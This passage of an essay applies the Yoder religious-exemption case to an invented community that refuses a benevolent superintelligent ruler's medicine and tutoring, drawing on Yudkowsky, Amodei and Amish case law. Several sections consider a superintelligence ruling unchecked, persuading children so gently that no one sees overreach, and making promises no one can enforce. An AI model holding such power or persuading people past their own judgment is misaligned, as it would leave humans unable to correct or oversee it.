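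Yudkowsky withdrew part of the protection in the same document because he came to worry that the rules about blocking would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He no longer guaranteed those rules at the start, but left them as something humanity might choose for a good place to live.

The system would also count what the holdouts would want after reflection, which may differ from what they say they want. Suppose they refuse the ruler because they believe God forbids it. If there is no God, and they would lose the belief on learning this, their refusal might count for little. Yudkowsky is much more cautious about humans overriding each other's stated wishes. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, "that settles it", although he mentions that society makes an exception for parents and children. He thinks a superintelligence needs different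 precautions, partly because it could predict people so much better. *Time to Think About ASI Constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the proposal makes rather strong assumptions about whether people's values would converge.

The third difficulty concerns children. Treating a sick girl against her parents' wishes is an action, so it seems to need wide agreement. But it would also avoid a specific outcome, her death, and avoiding an outcome seems to need very little agreement. Her parents and her future self can both claim the right to object.

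Yudkowsky feared that if the system gave each infant only what it extrapolated from that infant's own mind, it might turn babies into strange "super-infants" who never become human adults, because the plan for a baby to grow up is its parents' and not its own. He suspected that 95 percent of people would want to overrule the baby, and he was willing to let them, though he wasn't sure they would be right. He also included sending children to school in a list of practices that later generations might regard as crimes.

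Yudkowsky was asked why he would not write in a bill of rights. He answered that this would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's considered wishes would produce such a bill anyway. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off but could not otherwise change it. A holdout community would have no right to rely on until the considered wishes of everyone else had granted it one.

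Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, repeats that a few people with strong wishes can outweigh many with weak ones. For instance, hardly anybody would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply everything else, so a small group firmly opposed to it should be able to stop it. A note added in 2023 describes a danger in one bargaining method, which starts by assuming that each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. If 1 percent of people really wanted to create a hell for the rest, they could demand enormous concessions for not doing it. Anyone designing a veto for minorities with strong wishes therefore has to distinguish people who want to be left alone from people who want power over others. Parents who refuse medicine for a child are hard to classify because they want to be left alone to make a decision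 that affects someone else.

### Amodei's opt-out problem

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries that some people will turn down AI's benefits, much as some now turn down vaccines. He calls this the opt-out problem. The people worst at making decisions might reject the tools that would improve their decisions, fall further and further behind, and become a "dystopian underclass". He does not want an AI ruler, though, and doubts that governments should hand even their economic policy over to AI.

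He does not think it ethical to coerce anyone, and hopes that better public understanding of science will help. He also expects the problem to fade, because movements against technology have usually been vocal but had little effect, and most individuals eventually adopt a useful technology. He observes that the technologies societies do hold back are those they decide on collectively, such as nuclear power.

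Pennsylvania's measles outbreak supports him a little, since many Amish families accepted vaccination once nurses came to their homes. But his own distinction counts against the forecast, because the Amish decide collectively and have kept most of their children in the community through a century of cars, television and computers. If their population kept doubling every twenty years, today's 421,200 would become nearly 3.4 million in sixty years, so a holdout community that behaved like the Amish would not fade.

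Amodei's refusal to coerce people also doesn't settle what to do about their children. An adult can opt out of a cancer drug for herself, but a mother who declines it for her son is deciding for somebody else. If she is left alone, the boy goes without the drug.

Amodei treats refusal mainly as a failure to understand what is being offered. The political philosopher Risse (2023) is more respectful in *Learning from the Amish*, which argues that technology is political rather than neutral, and that in the age of AI it should be about as central to mainstream politics as it is to how the Amish run their affairs. *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, in The New Atlantis, makes a similar case. It takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means the study of which technologies different cultures choose to live with. All cultures make such choices, but the Amish make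 them consciously.

Neither argument shows that the Amish choose well, or that they are entitled to choose for their children. But both suggest that a holdout community could help everyone else by keeping the habit of making choices about technology. A majority that has handed its decisions to a superintelligent ruler has made the largest such choice of all, and may slowly lose that habit.

### The Yoder test on an invented community

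Stillwater, the community in this example, is fictional, and so are its numbers. No court has heard a case like this one, so applying *Yoder* to it is inference.

Stillwater has 5,000 people and about 100 births a year. Its members farm, run their own school for children up to age fourteen, and employ human doctors with today's medical knowledge. They believe obeying a machine is idolatry. One in 100 of their children dies before eighteen, roughly the risk American children face today. Among children outside Stillwater, who receive the ruling superintelligence's medicine, one in 10,000 does.

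The gap in schooling is also large. With the ruler's tutor, an ordinary eighteen-year-old reaches a level that people now reach at twenty-eight. A Stillwater child stops at fourteen with an eighth-grade education, which leaves her about fourteen school years behind, compared with at most two for the Amish children in *Yoder*. But the tutor teaches adults just as well, and someone who leaves Stillwater at eighteen could catch up in three years.

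The ruler requires every child to have its medicine and its tutor. Stillwater asks for an exemption from both.

If the ruler punishes parents who refuse, the burden on their religion is as clear as it was in *Yoder*. Under recent cases, however, courts would treat the tutor and medical requirements differently. A compulsory tutor would replace the parents as the main influence on their children's beliefs, which is the kind of burden that triggered strict scrutiny in *Mahmoud*. The medical requirement looks more like the vaccination rule in *Miller*, which the Second Circuit treated as a health measure and hardly scrutinised. Stillwater would also have to show that its objection is religious. A commune of atheists who refused the ruler because they value human self-government would fail under Burger's opinion, which classed Thoreau's rejection of society as philosophical rather than religious.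 No community could show centuries of refusing a superintelligent ruler, although the Amish have refused many other things for centuries.

Wisconsin argued that it had an interest in schooling because children need it to support themselves and to take part in democracy. Under this ruler both reasons almost disappear, since nobody needs a wage and the ruler makes the important decisions. Justice White's reason, that a child may want another kind of life, still applies. It is a good reason, but someone with free board and a perfect teacher could spend three years catching up without great difficulty. Stillwater would probably win the dispute over the tutor, provided that its own school teaches children to read and tells them that the tutor exists.

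Medicine differs from schooling because a child who dies at nine cannot catch up at eighteen, and she has lost her entire future on any reading of the "open future". Burger distinguished *Prince* because nobody had shown any harm to the Amish children's health. In Stillwater, about ten children die in a decade, and nearly all of them would have survived outside the community.

**Less restrictive means.** The ruler must still show that nothing milder would do. Suppose these are the choices:

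| Arrangement | Deaths before eighteen, per decade | What Stillwater has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | 10 | Nothing |
| Human doctors may use the ruler's discoveries when parents ask | 6 | An offer it can decline |
| The same, plus treatment by human doctors, whatever the parents say, when a child would otherwise die | 2 | Rare intervention against the parents' wishes |
| The ruler's full medicine, with constant monitoring | 0.1 | The ruler's presence in every home |

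The third arrangement saves eight of the ten children, and it rests on a principle American courts already apply when they order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses over their parents' refusal. Stillwater should lose to the extent that this arrangement requires.

Going from the third arrangement to the fourth would save about one more child every five years, but it would require watching 1,800 children all the time. Whether the ruler may do this depends on how one defines its interest. Preventing every preventable death would require constant monitoring, while the third arrangement is enough to protect children from grave and obvious danger. Existing law mostly follows the second definition. Pennsylvania does not remove toddlers from Amish farms because some fall through hay holes. But the ruler, unlike Pennsylvania, could prevent all those falls at no expense, so tolerance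 that seems sensible today might seem callous under its rule.

**Harm to outsiders.** The exemption would harm almost nobody outside Stillwater. The ruler's medicine would fully protect outsiders from measles, and teaching those who leave would cost very little. Stillwater therefore has a better case on this point than the Amish have today. But some activities could still threaten outsiders on a large scale. If Stillwater's young men began to build a superintelligence to defend the community, for example, the ruler would have as strong a reason to stop them as any government has ever had.

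That exception also shows the limit of what a community can win under *Yoder*. The Amish asked for an exemption from one rule and accepted the authority of the state that made it. Stillwater might win an exemption from the ruler's tutor and most of its medicine. But if the community denies that the ruler has any authority over it, even to stop a murder, it is asking for independence, and no exemption case supports that.

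### A ruler that judges its own case

In 1972 a court that Wisconsin did not control decided the Amish fathers' case, and they won because the state could not prove its claims about the children who leave the Amish. Stillwater would face a superintelligence that controlled the court and could prove its claims about the children who leave Stillwater.

The ruler would have excellent evidence, perhaps predicting child by child who will fall ill and who will want to leave, so nobody could dismiss its concerns as "highly speculative". But it would also be a party to the dispute. If it supplies the expert testimony, makes the law and hears the appeal, the people of Stillwater have only its word that ten children die and that the remedy is harmless. Human judges could hear the case, but they would be in the position of the trial judge in *Mast*, who believed the state's expert on septic tanks, and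 they would find a superintelligence's figures much harder to check than the wastewater in that case.

The New Atlantis quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that power lies with whoever determines "what the alternatives are to be". Stillwater may argue for one or another of the options in the table above, but in practice the ruler would decide what the options are.

The Amish are not entirely secure either, because the state could withdraw their exemption and the Supreme Court could overrule *Yoder*. But many different people would have to act against them, and a family could still move to another state, as Adin Yutzy did. A family would have nowhere else to go if a single ruler governed the whole Earth.

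Tegmark reasons that central control over long distances is wasteful, so the highest levels of a hierarchy would leave most local matters alone. This gives a village a little protection, but less than it gives a distant galaxy ruled from Earth, because a ruler could station a small part of itself nearby.

The Amish also benefited from clumsy officials. Iowa's governor backed down after people around the world saw a photograph of children running from a sheriff into a cornfield. A superintelligent ruler would not make that mistake. It might talk to the children so kindly and persuasively that they walked to the bus by themselves, and there would be no such photograph. That would be far better for the children than what happened in Hazleton or to the Wunderlichs, but it would also remove the main warning outsiders get when a government has gone too far.

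A benevolent superintelligent ruler could try to bind itself, for example by promising to obey a human court on questions about holdouts. The promise would be worth having, but nobody could enforce it. The community's safety would therefore depend on the ruler's character, which its builders would have had to get right before anyone in Stillwater could object.

### Leaving when the outside is hard to imagine

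Leaving Stillwater would be much easier in practical terms than leaving the Amish, though a leaver's mother would still grieve. The ruler could give everyone who left a home, an income and a tutor on the first night. If people still had jobs, it could also forbid employers to punish anyone for leaving.

Knowing roughly what other lives are like is the condition that becomes harder to meet. An Amish girl sees her neighbours drive to work and can imagine having a car. A girl from Stillwater might be choosing whether to join people who live for centuries, do not work and have altered their own minds. A class like the one in the archipelago could tell her that such people exist, but it could not easily teach her what being one of them is like.

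Young people who leave might also be unable to return. An Amish teenager can spend a year among cars and rock music and then ask for baptism. But if the superintelligence first gives those who leave a better memory or a calmer temperament, the person who considers returning will not be quite the person who left. A fair arrangement would let young people live outside for a year or two before the superintelligence offered them any such changes.

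The number of people who leave Stillwater would therefore be weak evidence of how good life there is. Even if everyone stayed, they might be content or just unable to picture anything else, and if everyone left, they might have been miserable or the superintelligence might have persuaded them to go. Retention rates are already hard to interpret for the Amish, who face no superhuman persuasion.

### The case for leaving them alone

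Kukathas fears one large authority more than many small ones. His fear makes the most sense when the ruler is a superintelligence, because it would be the largest authority possible and no election could remove it.

The best argument for leaving Stillwater alone is that the superintelligence might be wrong, and everyone else depends on it. Suppose a medicine it provides subtly changes people's character, but only after forty years. If everyone outside Stillwater had taken it, only Stillwater's residents could serve as a comparison. They would also be the only people who still knew how to deliver a baby or settle a quarrel without the superintelligence's help.

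But the children of Stillwater did not volunteer to be the comparison group. A medical researcher who let ten children die in a decade to preserve a control group would go to prison. The argument works far better for adults, who can accept the risk for themselves, than for a six-year-old boy with leukaemia. It also weakens as the number of such communities grows, because a thousand Stillwaters would hold five million people and lose 10,000 children a decade.

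Someone who would leave Stillwater entirely alone must therefore assume one of two things. The first is that parents have the authority to refuse a cure that would certainly save their child, which American law has mostly denied since *Prince*. The second is that the ruler is so likely to be mistaken, or to go from saving lives to remaking them, that letting it rescue even a dying child is too dangerous. The second assumption is not silly, but it contradicts the premise that the ruler is benevolent and competent, and anyone who holds it should also worry about the majority's children.

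### The case for a guaranteed minimum

The alternative is to let Stillwater live as it likes, provided that every child gets lifesaving treatment, learns to read, is told honestly about the outside world, and has a way to leave when she is old enough. Alexander and Tegmark arrived at much of this, though neither was writing about *Yoder*.

This demand is less partisan than most that a state could make. Ebels-Duggan showed how hard it is to choose options for a child without favouring somebody's values, but surviving to eighteen is useful in almost any life. A church that baptises only people who request it also needs children to live long enough to make that request. Human doctors could provide the treatment and a human teacher the lesson, so the community would have little direct contact with the superintelligence whose rule it rejects.

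The lesson is the riskier part. Stillwater would have good reason to distrust a text written by the ruler. People who grew up there and left might write a better one, and the community could read it first and add a reply. Defenders of the minimum have to assume that an honest account is possible, and that a child can hear it without the ruler's persuasion deciding the matter for her.

They must also assume that the minimum will stay low. As the ruler's medicine improves, more of ordinary life will look like neglect. A death rate of one in 100 is unremarkable now because nobody knows how to do much better. In a society where children almost never die, each death in Stillwater would bring calls to tighten the rules. Writing the minimum in fixed terms and letting only human voters raise it would slow this, but a majority that found the deaths unbearable could still vote to raise it.

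Fixed terms would also be harder to keep if the ruler learned to extend life. Suppose a treatment gives people 200 healthy years. If it works equally well at eighteen, Stillwater's children can decide for themselves, and there is no need to force it on anyone. If it works only before the age of ten, waiting until children are old enough to decide takes the choice away from them, much as it does with cochlear implants. A girl who missed the treatment might live to eighty-one, as the Amish do now, and know from about the age of twelve what her parents had turned down.
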